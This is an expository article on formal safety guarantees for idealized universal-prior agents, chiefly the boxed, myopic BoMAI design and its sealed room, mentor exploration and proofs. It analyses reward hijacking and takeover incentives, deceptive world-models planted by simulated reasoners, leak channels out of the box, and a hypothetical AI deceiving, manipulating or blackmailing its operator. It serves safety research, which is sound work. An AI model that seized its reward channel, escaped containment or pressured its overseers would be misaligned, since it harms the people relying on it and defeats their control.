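# Formal benignity guarantees for boxed, myopic and pessimistic agents built on universal-prior world-models

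## Universal-prior agents and the problem of manipulative world-models

A formal benignity guarantee is a theorem that, under listed assumptions, an exactly specified learning agent will not seek power over the world around it, or will not cause unprecedented kinds of harm. Marcus Hutter of the Australian National University, Michael Cohen of Oxford and co-authors have proved several such theorems since 2019. One concerns BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), an agent in a sealed room that maximizes reward only within the current episode. Others concern a pessimistic agent that defers to a human mentor, and a cautious imitator that copies a trusted person.

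All of these agents are idealizations, because they learn by weighing every world that a computer could simulate, which no physical computer can do. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) defend studying such agents by arguing that "future AI" is too informal a concept to evaluate, so anyone who wants to prove something about it must replace it with a well-defined algorithm.

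Two different worries motivate the theorems. The first is that an agent that understands the world correctly may have good reason to take control of its own reward. The second is that an agent may misunderstand the world and follow predictions that somebody has shaped to steer it. With the priors these agents use, that somebody may exist inside one of the agent's own hypotheses.

### Agents and world-models

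At each step, the agent takes an action, then receives an observation (such as a line of text) and a reward between 0 and 1. The history is the record of all actions, observations and rewards so far. A policy π gives the probability of each possible next action, given the history. A world-model ν gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward, given the history and an action. The true environment μ is the world-model that generates the actual observations and rewards. Together, π and ν determine the probability of every possible history, and therefore the value of π in ν, which is how much reward π would collect on average if ν were true.

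*Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) treats a world-model as a black box that turns histories and actions into probabilities. It need not contain anything a person would recognize as a picture of the world. Most of the theory of reinforcement learning (learning from reward by trial and error) assumes that the next observation depends only on the latest observation and action. Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), and the work on benign agents drop that assumption. They allow a world-model to depend on the whole history, and the world to contain traps from which an agent never recovers.

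### Learning by Bayes' rule

A Bayesian agent starts with a set of world-models and a prior, which gives each model ν a positive weight w(ν), with all the weights adding up to 1. Experience then turns the prior into a posterior. After a history h, the weight of ν is

w(ν | h) = w(ν) · ν(h) / Σ w(ν′) · ν′(h),

where ν(h) is the probability that ν gives to the observations and rewards in h, taking the actions in h as fixed, and the sum runs over all the models ν′ in the set. Models that gave high probability to what happened gain weight at the expense of the rest.

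There are two common ways to make a prediction from a posterior. The Bayes mixture, written ξ, averages the predictions of all the models, weighted by their posterior probabilities. The maximum a posteriori (MAP) method uses only the predictions of the model with the highest posterior probability.

A small example shows how much these can differ. An agent has one button, and each press gives a reward of either 0 or 1. Model F assigns a probability of 0.5 to a reward of 1, and model G assigns it 0.8. F is simpler and starts with a prior weight of 0.75, while G starts with 0.25. The agent presses the button three times and gets a reward of 1 each time.

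| Rewards of 1 so far | Posterior weight of G | Mixture's probability of another | MAP model's probability of another |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.575 | 0.5 (F) |
| 1 | 0.348 | 0.604 | 0.5 (F) |
| 2 | 0.460 | 0.638 | 0.5 (F) |
| 3 | 0.577 | 0.673 | 0.8 (G) |

After the first press, G's unnormalized weight is 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2 and F's is 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375, so G's posterior weight is 0.2 / 0.575 = 0.348. The mixture's prediction rises gradually with each reward, while the MAP prediction stays the same for two presses and then jumps. A model with a posterior weight of 0.01 can shift a predicted probability in the mixture by at most 0.01, whereas it has no effect on a MAP agent's predictions until it has the highest posterior weight, at which point the agent uses only that model.

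### The universal prior and AIXI

An agent that might face any environment needs more than two world-models. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior over everything computable. Each program's weight halves with every extra bit of length, so a program ten bits longer than another gets 1/1,024 of its weight. Running time doesn't affect the weight, so a program that takes a trillion years to print its first digit gets the same weight as a fast one of equal length. A universal prior is a prior of this kind, which gives positive weight to every computable world-model and more weight to simpler ones.

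There is more than one such prior, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. Translating between two languages adds only a fixed number of bits, but that number can be large.

Hutter applied Solomonoff's idea to agents in 2000. His AIXI is the policy with the highest value in the universal mixture, the Bayes mixture over all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. (Hutter's class is slightly wider, because it also includes models whose probabilities a computer can only approximate from below, and whose probabilities may sum to less than 1.) Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* starts with the decision-theoretic rule for acting when the true distribution μ is known, then replaces the unknown μ with the universal mixture. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015), by Leike and Hutter, gives the formal version.

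AIXI is uncomputable, and Leike proves that no finite computation can even approximate it, although computable procedures do converge to agents that are nearly as good. Programs that people have run, such as MC-AIXI-CTW, use a much smaller set of hypotheses, a mixture of models that look back only a limited number of steps. BoMAI derives from AIXI and keeps its vast set of hypotheses, but plans with the MAP model, within one episode.

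### Why experience corrects some predictions and not others

Suppose the true environment μ has positive prior weight w(μ), however small. The mixture ξ is a weighted sum that includes μ, so ξ(h) is at least w(μ) · μ(h) for every history h. Taking logarithms shows that the mixture's total log loss over the whole future exceeds that of a predictor that knows μ by at most log₂(1/w(μ)) bits. If μ has weight 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, for example, the excess is at most 1,000 bits. Each step at which the mixture's predictions differ from μ's adds to this excess in expectation, so the differences converge to zero with probability 1.

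The MAP model needs a further argument because the model with the most posterior weight can change. Cohen and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, the posterior weight of the true model never falls below some positive number, so the leading model always has at least that much weight. A leading model that kept giving wrong probabilities for the agent's observations would lose weight relative to the true model and eventually lose the lead. For the full convergence result, they extend an earlier theorem by Hutter about sequence prediction to agents by imagining an outside observer who predicts the entire interaction, including the actions. Each world-model, combined with the agent's policy, is then one hypothesis about a single long sequence. The corresponding result for AIXI in *AIXIjs* (2017), the write-up of a software demonstration, is that the agent learns the true value of its own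 policy in the limit.

The qualification "its own" matters because experience tests only on-policy predictions, which concern the actions the agent takes, and not off-policy predictions, which concern actions it doesn't take. Bayes' rule multiplies a model's weight by the probability the model assigned to what happened, so its predictions for other actions have no effect. Suppose the agent in the example has a second button, and two models with prior weights in the ratio of 3 to 1 agree about the first button but disagree about the second. After the agent presses the first button a million times, the ratio is still 3 to 1.

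An agent can get stuck this way forever. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), also by Leike and Hutter, gives the standard demonstration, the "dogmatic prior". It starts with any computable policy, such as doing nothing, and a world-model in which any departure from that policy brings zero reward from then on. The dogmatic prior puts nearly all its weight on this model and the rest on an ordinary universal mixture. Every computable world-model still has positive weight, so the new prior is as universal as the ordinary one. An agent that expects tolerable rewards from doing nothing will do nothing, and will never collect the evidence against the model, even though its on-policy predictions may be perfect throughout.

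*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) suggests better exploration as a remedy, for example Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws one world-model at random according to its posterior weight and acts on it for a while. Leike proves that Thompson sampling approaches optimal behaviour in the long run, but warns that exploration can lead into traps. An agent powerful enough to be a concern is poorly suited to learning by trial and error, which is why Cohen and Hutter's designs rely on mentors for exploration.

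### Reasoners inside the hypotheses

The world-model errors discussed so far have been unintentional. In a 2016 blog post, "What does the universal prior actually look like?", the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that a universal prior would also include models that are deliberately wrong.

Suppose someone feeds a camera's readings to a universal-prior predictor and bases important decisions on its forecasts. One program that predicts the readings computes our universe from its basic laws and then picks out the camera. The laws may be short, but the program also has to specify one small device on one planet and how to read it. This makes the program fairly long, so a program that produces the same readings in a less direct way could be shorter.

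In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Mark Xu illustrates how a roundabout program can be shorter than a direct one. He imagines a version of Python in which every character of code has to appear ten times. The shortest way to write almost any program in it is to put ordinary Python inside quotation marks, where the rule does not apply, and pass it to the command that runs text as code. Any safety property that the new language had and ordinary Python lacked would be useless, because the shortest programs would bypass it.

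In Christiano's argument, the second system is another universe. A very short program can compute a world governed by laws, such as Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few rules. If they run long enough, some of these worlds will plausibly evolve life, and then reasoners with goals who spread and gain control of much of their world. The program also needs a rule that turns events in its universe into output, such as "read this cell at regular intervals".

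These simulated inhabitants eventually study physics and discover that the laws of their universe are extremely simple in some model of computation. They infer that other people's universal priors include a program computing their universe, so anyone who relies on such a prior relies partly on them. They cannot see the output rule, but they can work out which rules would be simplest and try to control as many of those as they can without much effort. Christiano later retold the argument from the inhabitants' side, in the discussion under *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*. In his story they conduct extreme high-energy experiments, write messages in star-sized clumps of matter and build enormous numbers of cameras, and they never find out whether any of it worked. Xu puts us in the inhabitants' position. The prior includes a program that computes our own universe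 and prints a 1 every hour if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon, and we could control its output by moving iron.

The inhabitants next consider which civilizations use universal priors to make important decisions. They study those civilizations, by simulation if they have the resources, and send out through their channels the data that the users are about to see. Correct predictions increase the program's posterior weight. Once the program has enough weight and a decision they care about comes up, they send a false prediction chosen to sway that decision in their favor. A manipulative world-model is a program of this kind, which predicts accurately for a time and then makes false predictions that steer whoever relies on it.

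Xu argues that a program that predicts correctly at first and deceives later needs no extra code for the change, so the change doesn't reduce its weight. The code specifies only the physics and the output rule, and the deception comes from the inhabitants' own reasoning. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* raises the difficulty that the universal prior is uncomputable, so nobody inside a program can run it or exactly simulate anyone who does. The argument therefore has to be about inhabitants who reason about the prior approximately, much as people do.

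How much prior weight such programs get is disputed, but the effect of a given weight is easy to calculate. Suppose a manipulative world-model matches the true probabilities exactly for a million steps. Bayes' rule multiplies its weight and the true model's weight by the same factor at every step, so the ratio of their weights stays the same as in the prior. If the manipulative program is ten bits shorter than the true one, its weight is 1,024 times larger throughout, and a MAP agent may well be planning with it when it makes its false prediction. If it is ten bits longer, its weight is 1,024 times smaller, and it never becomes the MAP model while it is still predicting correctly. The convergence theorems hold in both cases. A false on-policy prediction reduces the manipulative model's weight, but only after the agent has acted on that prediction.

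Off-policy lies are even easier to sustain. The inhabitants could predict truthfully what follows from the one action they want and falsely predict disaster for all the others. The agent would then take that action, observe what the model predicted, and have no reason to revise its beliefs. A dogmatic prior creates the same problem, but here the inhabitants choose the false beliefs.

### What a reward maximizer does with a correct model

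Removing every manipulator would not make AIXI safe. Suppose a person rewards the agent for good work by pressing keys on a computer. As Cohen and colleagues point out, the hypothesis that reward depends on which key someone presses is true and computable, so AIXI's posterior will probably concentrate on it. In that model, AIXI can get the right key pressed either by doing good work or by taking control of the keyboard and of anyone who might take it back.

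A toy calculation shows when a takeover earns more reward than honest work. Suppose honest work earns 0.8 per step, while a takeover requires 50 steps without reward and then earns 1 per step permanently. Over 1,000 steps, honest work earns 800 and the takeover earns 950. Even if the attempt has a one-in-ten chance of failing and earning nothing, its expected reward is 855. Over 100 steps, honest work earns 80 and a successful takeover earns 50. This is roughly the reasoning behind BoMAI's single-episode objective.

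Cohen and colleagues' 2019 paper repeats an earlier verdict that such "reward hijacking" is "just the correct way for a reward maximizer to behave". It is an example of what Steve Omohundro described in 2008 and others call instrumental convergence, in which agents with very different goals have reason to seek power because power helps achieve nearly any goal. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Hutter and his colleagues list less dramatic routes to the same end. An agent might alter the program that computes its reward, or influence the human feedback that trains that program. They compare this to a 1954 experiment in which an electrode directly stimulated the pleasure centre of rats' brains.

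Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, see a basic obstacle to teaching an agent that the reward only stands for something else. When people send a high reward because they like the state of the world, the agent may conclude that they liked the sending of the reward itself, and no observation can refute this. As long as nobody interferes with the reward, a model in which it tracks the state of the world and a model in which it tracks the signal make identical predictions. The two models differ only about actions the agent has not yet taken, so its experience cannot show which is correct.

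### Three things to ask of a guarantee

Given these dangers, the word "benign" in a theorem tells the reader very little on its own. The reader has to know what the theorem excludes, since an agent with no incentive to shape the outside world might still produce text that harms the person who reads it. The reader also has to know when the theorem starts to apply, because a guarantee that holds only in the limit is compatible with a catastrophe in the first week. Finally, the reader has to know whether the proof assumes only that the prior gives the truth some weight, or also that it gives manipulative models little weight.

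The convergence theorem for MAP predictions, for example, rules out lasting error only about the actions that the agent takes, and it applies only from some unspecified step onward. Its assumption about the prior is very mild, since any universal prior gives the truth positive weight if the world is computable. But the assumption also allows a manipulative world-model to have more prior weight than the truth, and such a model can guide the agent for any finite length of time before the theorem applies.

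## The sealed room and the single-episode objective

BoMAI is designed so that it can never gain by seizing control of its reward. Its computer sits in a room that no information can leave during an episode, and its objective covers only that episode.

### One episode

A human operator enters the room and starts an episode, which locks the door. The computer inside has no connection to the outside world. It runs a formally verified operating system, meaning there is a mathematical proof that its code meets its specification.

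Each episode has a fixed number of timesteps. Before the first timestep, BoMAI selects its MAP model and finds the policy that would earn the most reward in that model by the end of the episode. In some episodes, a human mentor chooses the actions instead. Each action is text of limited length shown on a screen. The operator reads it and enters a reply, also of limited length, along with a reward between 0 and 1. For example, an operator who wants a plan for a cancer study might read a draft, score it, type some objections and wait for the next draft.

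The operator can leave early by pressing a button, but the episode ends before the door opens. The computer records a reward of 0 and an empty observation for every remaining timestep. Each episode has a time limit, and the next one starts only when an operator begins it.

Cohen and colleagues don't count the human operator as a safety measure. An automatic scorer could replace the operator for simple tasks, but nobody knows how to write a program that recognizes a good argument or a promising research agenda.

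### Why influence outside the room is worthless to BoMAI

The informal case for the design has four steps:

1. BoMAI chooses its actions only to maximize reward in the current episode.
2. It cannot affect the outside world until the operator leaves the room, which ends the episode.
3. By then, the operator has already given all of the episode's rewards.
4. So no effect on the outside world can help BoMAI get more of the reward it is maximizing.

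The argument needs both the room and the single-episode objective. Suppose an episode has 10 timesteps, each with a reward between 0 and 1, and honest work earns 0.7 per step, for a total of 7. If BoMAI persuaded the operator to leave at step 3 and build machines to take over the reward channel, it would earn at most 3, because the other seven rewards would be 0. If the operator left after step 10 instead, the machines would come too late to add anything to the 7. But if the objective covered two episodes, honest work would earn 14, and machines that took over after the first episode could raise the total to 17. Without the room, an agent with a network connection might seize the reward channel after step 3 and earn 2.1 + 7 = 9.1 within a single episode.

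Cohen and colleagues express the same idea in a causal diagram, whose arrows run from causes to effects. During an episode, BoMAI's actions influence the operator and the room, which determine the observations and rewards. Arrows connect the room and the outside world only between episodes, when the operator can leave and return. An action in episode 5 can therefore change the outside world, which can affect rewards in episode 6, but no path leads from the action through the outside world to a reward in episode 5. In the terminology of Tom Everitt and colleagues, who developed this kind of diagram, the agent has no "actionable intervention incentive" on the state of the outside world.

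The argument requires BoMAI to believe that the outside world can't affect its current rewards. BoMAI can still know that the outside world exists, and a sufficiently advanced agent would infer this without observing it directly. The causal diagram doesn't establish the required belief, because it describes the real situation, whereas BoMAI plans with a world-model that it has to learn. A model could predict every reward correctly so far and still imply that tampering with the computer's memory after the episode would raise the reward. Cohen and colleagues rely on the prior to exclude such models, and they conclude that a reassuring causal diagram does not guarantee reassuring behaviour.

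In 2019 Cohen posted an early version of the design online and offered cash prizes for the best criticism. In the resulting discussion, *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, a commenter called cousin_it raised two questions about the boundary between episodes. The first was whether BoMAI, after receiving a low reward at the start of episode 117, might arrange for people to rerun that episode many times with better rewards. The second was whether it might instead make a deal with its versions in episodes 116 and 118, with each version helping the others because it expects them to reason the same way.

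Cohen replied that BoMAI is a causal decision theorist. It values an action only for what the action causes, so it has no reason to keep a bargain with its past self. He added that every world-model treats episode 117 as a single stretch of actions and rewards, so no action can make the episode happen twice. Another commenter objected that BoMAI might still cause people to run copies of it, in the hope of being a copy that gets a high reward. Cohen accepted that a world-model could tie reward to a randomly chosen copy. But people could make the copies only after the operator had left, so this is another form of the tampered-memory problem, and the prior has to deal with it.

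### A room that no signal can leave

Step 2 of the argument is a strong physical claim, and an appendix to the 2021 paper describes a room for which it might hold. Cohen and colleagues call the construction elaborate but "well within the budget of a nation or a large company".

The operator sits in a glass box. A near-vacuum surrounds the glass, followed by a concrete box, another near-vacuum and another concrete box. A Faraday cage, which blocks electromagnetic signals, surrounds the outermost layer. Each layer has an airtight door. The computer is in the inner wall of the inner concrete box, where the operator can see the screen but can't take the machine apart. To type, the operator blocks laser beams that pass through the glass box.

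If the pressure rises in either vacuum, for example because the operator has broken the glass, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the whole structure. Cohen and colleagues consider the operator's job much safer than a coal miner's or an astronaut's. Blocking one laser beam, which serves as the exit button, ends the episode, disarms the explosives, lets air into the vacuums and unlocks the doors.

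These precautions are directed at the operator as much as at the computer. As Joe Collman pointed out in the 2019 discussion, the builders have to rule out every way for information to escape, even if BoMAI has already won the operator over. The appendix therefore asks what a person with only a body and some clothes could signal to the outside. It makes three assumptions:

- Information travels only by matter waves (such as sound), packets of matter, light or gravitational waves.
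- The operator cannot start a nuclear reaction.
- The operator cannot control the emission of any massive particles from their body that pass through glass.

Vibration is the hardest channel to close, because the glass box needs at least one solid support unless the whole apparatus is in orbit. A person can produce only a limited amount of energy during an episode, which rules out signals at very high frequencies. Very low frequencies are too slow to carry much information before the episode ends, so only a finite band remains. One part of the support would weaken vibrations in this band, perhaps with noise cancelling, and another would add enough random vibration to mask the rest. Cohen and colleagues argue that this could keep the leak below any chosen number of bits, though they don't work out the engineering.

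They also consider more exotic channels. An operator could in theory send a message by moving to block neutrinos, but a human body stops only about one neutrino every few years. A layer of lead could block muons, the other natural particles that would pass through the walls. The gravitational waves from a person's movements are far too weak to detect.

One commenter in *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* thought all this was thorough engineering but still wouldn't trust the box to hold a superintelligence, because there might be a channel that nobody knows about. Cohen answered that relying on a proof of physical impossibility is different from trying to outsmart an AI. The commenter replied that such a proof holds only under a particular model of physics, and that a superintelligence may understand physics better than its builders. Cohen then claimed only that it was extremely likely that a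 person or computer with a limited energy supply has no other way to transmit information. This is reasonable, but it makes BoMAI's safety depend on a claim about physics that no theorem about the algorithm can establish.

A software sandbox, which restricts what a program can do on an ordinary computer, is much weaker than BoMAI's box, which also contains the person who reads the output. A sandbox depends on a large amount of code being correct, often on a machine with a network connection. Even a perfect sandbox usually leaves the readers outside, free to act on the output while the program is still earning reward. An action can then affect the outside world and, through it, a reward in the same episode, which is the path that the causal diagram leaves out. Cohen made a similar point about the "AI box" experiments, in which one person plays a confined AI and tries to talk another into releasing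 it. He wrote that this AI is not really boxed because its text goes straight to someone in the outside world.

### What BoMAI can do to the operator

An operator shut in with BoMAI is exposed to whatever text earns the most reward. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography and decision theory, asked Cohen whether a "benign" agent would hack the operator's mind to maximize reward if it could. Cohen confirmed that the design guarantees nothing about what happens to the operator. By "benign" he meant only that the agent has no goals in the outside world that serve its pursuit of reward. He awarded Dai a prize for objecting to the word, and the paper's title now uses "unambitious" instead.

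The milder problem is that BoMAI has an incentive to be convincing, but has to be correct only when the operator can tell the difference. The door rule can make this worse. In Dai's example, an operator describes their symptoms and asks whether they need emergency treatment. If the true answer is yes, BoMAI will say no, because it gets zero reward for the rest of the episode if the operator leaves for the hospital. Cohen conceded that BoMAI is suited only to tasks that an operator can judge without leaving. As a partial remedy, Dai suggested that the operator give a single reward for the whole episode, so that BoMAI gains nothing by keeping them in the room.

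Cohen and colleagues regard deception as a fault that people can safely fix by trial and error. If a solution from BoMAI turns out to be wrong, the operators understand the problem better and ask for another. In the next episode they ask for the best argument that this new proposal will fail, which makes them better judges of the proposal after it. Dai doubted that two episodes would be enough, since BoMAI would also optimize the criticism to sound good. The operators would then need a criticism of the criticism, and so on through a tree of arguments that grows exponentially.

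Dai was more worried about what a manipulated operator might do after leaving the room. He was less concerned about hypnosis than about BoMAI presenting a world view that implies the operator should be generous to it, or a series of answers that feel extremely insightful. He thought there was a more than 90% chance that something like this would be BoMAI's best strategy if episodes and answers were long enough. The operator might then want to spread these ideas. Dai feared that bad but very persuasive ideas could permanently prevent humanity from working out difficult moral and philosophical questions, though he didn't expect the operator to conquer the world.

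Cohen agreed that BoMAI might make its operator devoted to it. But he argued that most people with an unusual motive can't cause a global catastrophe, and that BoMAI has no incentive to teach the operator how. Both men accepted that a superintelligence that set out to corrupt civilization with an idea would probably succeed, but they disagreed about how likely this is to happen by accident. Cohen argued that, by default, surprising things happen only when something optimizes for them.

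This reply works well against elaborate catastrophes that require many deliberate steps. It works less well against the spread of bad ideas. BoMAI doesn't optimize for spread, but it does optimize for persuasiveness, and a message that persuades a careful operator may also persuade the people the operator talks to. Cohen relies on a similar connection when he expects BoMAI to advance science. Scientific progress isn't BoMAI's objective, but he expects that research proposals that satisfy an expert operator will tend to be good ones.

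Cohen proposed dividing the room in two to make manipulation harder. A second operator would watch the first for signs of hypnosis and could do nothing except end the episode. If the arrangement failed, people could change it and try again. Dai thought repeated attempts would add to the danger, because if some forms of manipulation are catastrophic, blocking each harmless form as it appears makes BoMAI more likely to eventually find a catastrophic one.

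### Is the easy route to reward what keeps BoMAI safe?

Another commenter in *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* argued that the AI's ability to manipulate the operator provides most of the safety, and that the rest of the design hardly matters. The commenter reasoned that an AI with an easy way to get maximum reward will never try anything harder. On this view, an operator who resists manipulation makes the system more dangerous, because escaping from the room may become the easier way to get reward.

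Cohen disagreed. He said that BoMAI is safe because it has no goals in the outside world, which is true if and only if the box is secure. He wrote that if the commenter was right about the box, the setup is not safe, and promising the agent high reward for a few easy tasks would not make it safe.

The commenter had already made an exception for an agent that prefers a 99.99% certainty of reward to a 99.98% certainty, and BoMAI is such an agent. It maximizes expected reward exactly, and effort doesn't count against a plan unless it reduces reward. BoMAI would choose a difficult route with an expected reward of 0.999 per step over an easy one with 0.998. The safety valve is therefore reliable only if the easy route leaves nothing to gain, so Cohen has the stronger argument. The commenter's warning about resistant operators still applies if the box leaks, because anything that makes manipulation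 harder then makes the leak relatively more attractive.

The same dispute affects how useful BoMAI can be. A commenter pointed out that it will never solve a problem harder than hacking the operator, because hacking would earn the same reward more easily. Cohen expected people to be hard to hack compared with most tasks. Someone who shares his confidence in the box can make operators even harder to hack, by training them or adding monitors, without giving up any safety.

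### Blackmail

BoMAI could also threaten the operator with damage to the outside world unless it receives high reward. Cohen and colleagues take this more seriously than deception, because BoMAI doesn't care about the outside world and so has no incentive to call off a threat. They give two reasons for not considering such threats extremely dangerous.

BoMAI can affect the outside world only through what the operator does after leaving the room. An operator who receives a threat can defeat it by doing nothing related to the episode after leaving, so BoMAI could hardly make a credible threat. A threat of existential catastrophe is also probably not the most credible one available.

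The first answer works against a threat that needs the operator's knowing cooperation, but Cohen and colleagues also say that an operator might act as BoMAI's agent without knowing it. BoMAI could claim to have planted an idea that will do harm whatever the operator decides, and the operator would need to believe this only until the episode ends. The claim might be a bluff, but an operator who has spent hours with a very persuasive machine would struggle to tell. The second answer is a guess about which threats would work, and no theorem supports it.

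### Variants that aim at correct answers

Cohen and colleagues describe two modifications meant to produce answers that are correct and not merely convincing. One adapts *AI Safety via Debate*, a 2018 proposal by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei. An operator asks a yes-or-no question, two AI agents argue about it over a text channel, and the operator decides. One agent receives a reward if the decision is yes, and the other if it is no. This setup is meant to make false arguments convincing less often, because an intelligent opponent is looking for their flaws.

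In an ordinary debate, either agent could win by gaining power in the world and forcing the outcome. Cohen and colleagues therefore put both agents in the sealed room with the operator and make both lose if the door opens before the debate ends. In the 2019 discussion, Cohen and Dai also considered how the agents would plan. Each would have to simulate the other, which is impossible if both are at full strength. Cohen suggested that each agent could instead model the world as responding to both its own actions and its opponent's, and assume that the opponent always makes the most inconvenient choice.

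Dai then asked what the operator should do when a losing agent, A, claims that its opponent, B, is manipulating the operator's mind and that the operator must stop reading B's messages. The operator can't hear B's defence without taking the risk. Cohen first suggested that the operator stop reading B and toss coins to give A a 25% chance of winning. Dai pointed out that B would then win 75% of the time by manipulating the operator, even after A had exposed it. Cohen then appealed to the assumption that misleading a judge is harder than exposing someone else's attempt to do so. If that is true, A can explain what is wrong with B's messages while the operator keeps reading. But the assumption rules out weaknesses in human psychology that work like software bugs, where a message does its damage before anyone can object. Dai could find no argument for the assumption in the debate paper, and Cohen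 had little to add.

The other variant, "enlightening" BoMAI, receives no reward from the operator. Each episode ends with a description of a possible event, and the operator enters a credence c, the probability they now assign to the event. A log later records whether the event happened. BoMAI's score is log c if the event happened and log(1 − c) if it did not, and BoMAI chooses its messages to maximize the expected score.

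Suppose BoMAI gives an event a probability of 0.9. Its expected score for a credence c is 0.9 · ln c + 0.1 · ln(1 − c).

| Operator's credence | BoMAI's expected score |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | −0.693 |
| 0.90 | −0.325 |
| 0.99 | −0.470 |

The score is highest when the operator's credence equals BoMAI's own, so BoMAI scores lower if it makes the operator too confident or leaves them uninformed. BoMAI predicts the log as a sequence that continues independently of its actions, so it has no incentive to try to make the event come true. The sealed room is still necessary because BoMAI would otherwise have an incentive to gain power and replace the operator with somebody better at prediction.

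Much depends on which events the operator has to predict. Cohen described an earlier version of the idea in *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, with predictions drawn at random from a fixed set of tasks. If asked how to cure cancer, that system might reply that the operator knows less about economics and teach that instead. If the tasks were to predict whether drugs would work, the simplest advice would be to predict failure every time, since most drugs fail. Choosing events related to the question would help with the first problem, and a better scoring rule might help with the second. Even then, BoMAI would have no particular reason to explain anything, because it could get the same score by teaching the operator to trust whatever number it suggests.

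## How BoMAI explores through a human mentor and reaches human-level reward

BoMAI has to learn how to earn reward inside the sealed room. If it always followed its leading world-model, it might settle on a poor strategy and never find out that the strategy was poor, like an agent with a dogmatic prior. It therefore lets a human mentor choose the actions in some episodes. In the 2021 paper, Cohen and colleagues prove four theorems about how often BoMAI needs the mentor and how much reward it eventually earns.

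### When the mentor takes over

At the start of each episode, BoMAI finds its MAP model and the best policy in that model, π*. It then calculates its expected information gain, IG, which is how much it would expect to learn if the mentor ran the episode. With probability p = min(1, η × IG), the mentor chooses every action in the episode. Otherwise BoMAI follows π*.

The designers choose the constant η, and a larger η means more episodes for the mentor. The mentor is a different person from the operator.

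BoMAI also has a prior over the policies the mentor might be following. The weight of a pair (ν, π) is the weight of the world-model ν times the weight of the mentor policy π. BoMAI updates the world-model weights using every episode, but it updates the policy weights using only the episodes in which the mentor acts.

Let w be the weights of the pairs before an episode and w′ the weights after it. Then

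IG = E[ Σ w′(ν, π) · log( w′(ν, π) / w(ν, π) ) ],

where the sum runs over all pairs. This sum, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the episode leaves the weights unchanged and positive otherwise. The expectation E averages over everything that BoMAI thinks might happen in an episode led by the mentor. BoMAI thus plans with a single model but uses all of its models to decide when to ask for help.

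Suppose two world-models with weights 0.75 and 0.25 agree about one button and disagree about another, so that a single press of the second button would show which model is right. That press would provide 0.81 bits of information on average. BoMAI never presses the second button itself, because the first button is better according to the leading model. The mentor is known to press the second button in one of every ten episodes it leads. The expected information gain from a mentor-led episode is therefore 0.081 bits, and with η = 1 the mentor leads 8.1% of episodes. This percentage stays the same until the mentor presses the second button, then drops to zero. On average this takes about 123 episodes, of which the mentor leads ten.

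A fixed exploration schedule would be simpler but less reliable. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) point out that an agent exploring with probability 1/t at step t can miss features that appear at ever longer intervals. If a feature appears only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, the agent will explore at an average of just one of those steps over its entire lifetime, because ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1.

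### What the proofs assume

The main assumption is prior support. BoMAI must assign positive prior weight to the true environment μ, as one of its world-models, and to the mentor's true policy πʰ, as one of its candidate policies. One way to satisfy this is to include every computable world-model and every computable policy.

The prior must also have finite entropy. Its entropy, Ent(w), is the average of log(1/w) over all the pairs and measures how uncertain BoMAI is at the start. A prior over infinitely many models can have infinite entropy, but Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI's prior, which penalizes memory use, has finite entropy.

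### How quickly BoMAI stops needing the mentor

If we square BoMAI's exploration probability p for each episode and add up the squares over its infinite lifetime, the expected total is finite (Theorem 1).

The rule for calling the mentor makes p at most η · IG, so p² is at most η · p · IG. The product p · IG is the chance of a mentor episode times the information BoMAI expects from one, so it can't exceed the information BoMAI expects from the episode overall. Over its lifetime, BoMAI can't expect to gain more than Ent(w), the information it lacked at the start. The sum of p², averaged over all the worlds and mentors that BoMAI considers possible, is therefore at most η · Ent(w).

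The actual world and mentor are one pair in this average, with weight w(πʰ) · w(μ). No other pair can contribute a negative amount, so the sum for the actual pair, multiplied by its weight, is also at most η · Ent(w). Dividing by the weight gives

E[Σ p²] ≤ η · Ent(w) / ( w(πʰ) · w(μ) ).

In the button example, this bound is fairly tight. The expected sum is about 123 × 0.081², or 0.81, while the bound is 1.08 if the leading model is true and 3.24 if the other model is true.

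In a realistic world, the truth has a tiny prior weight, which makes the bound enormous. Since p is at most 1, the sum over the first N episodes is at most N, so the bound adds no information until N exceeds it. The table shows how long that takes if η · Ent(w) = 1 and BoMAI completes one episode per hour.

| Joint prior weight of the true world and mentor | Bound on the sum | Time before the bound has any force |
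|---|---|---|
| 2⁻¹⁰ | 1,024 | 43 days |
| 2⁻²⁰ | about 1 million | 120 years |
| 2⁻⁴⁰ | about 1.1 trillion | 125 million years |
| 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ | about 10³⁰¹ | about 10²⁹⁷ years |

Even 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ is probably too high, because 1,000 bits is only 125 characters of text, which is very little for describing both the world and a person's behaviour. BoMAI might need the mentor far less often than the bound allows, but Theorem 1 gives no reason to count on this within a human lifetime.

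A finite sum of squares also allows infinitely many mentor episodes. If p were 1/i in episode i, the squares would add up to about 1.64, but the probabilities would add up to infinity, and the mentor would lead infinitely many episodes with probability 1. On average, it would lead about 14 of the first million episodes and 21 of the first billion. In general, if the expected sum of squares is B, the mentor leads at most √(B · N) of the first N episodes on average, or at most 1,000 of the first million when B = 1.

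In their 2019 version, Cohen and colleagues say the theorem essentially means that p, BoMAI's exploration probability, shrinks faster than 1/√i. The 2021 paper makes this claim only about the expected value of p. Each claim would follow if the quantity it describes fell steadily, but p can rise again after a quiet period if new evidence gives BoMAI more to learn. The squares can still have a finite sum if such increases become rare enough.

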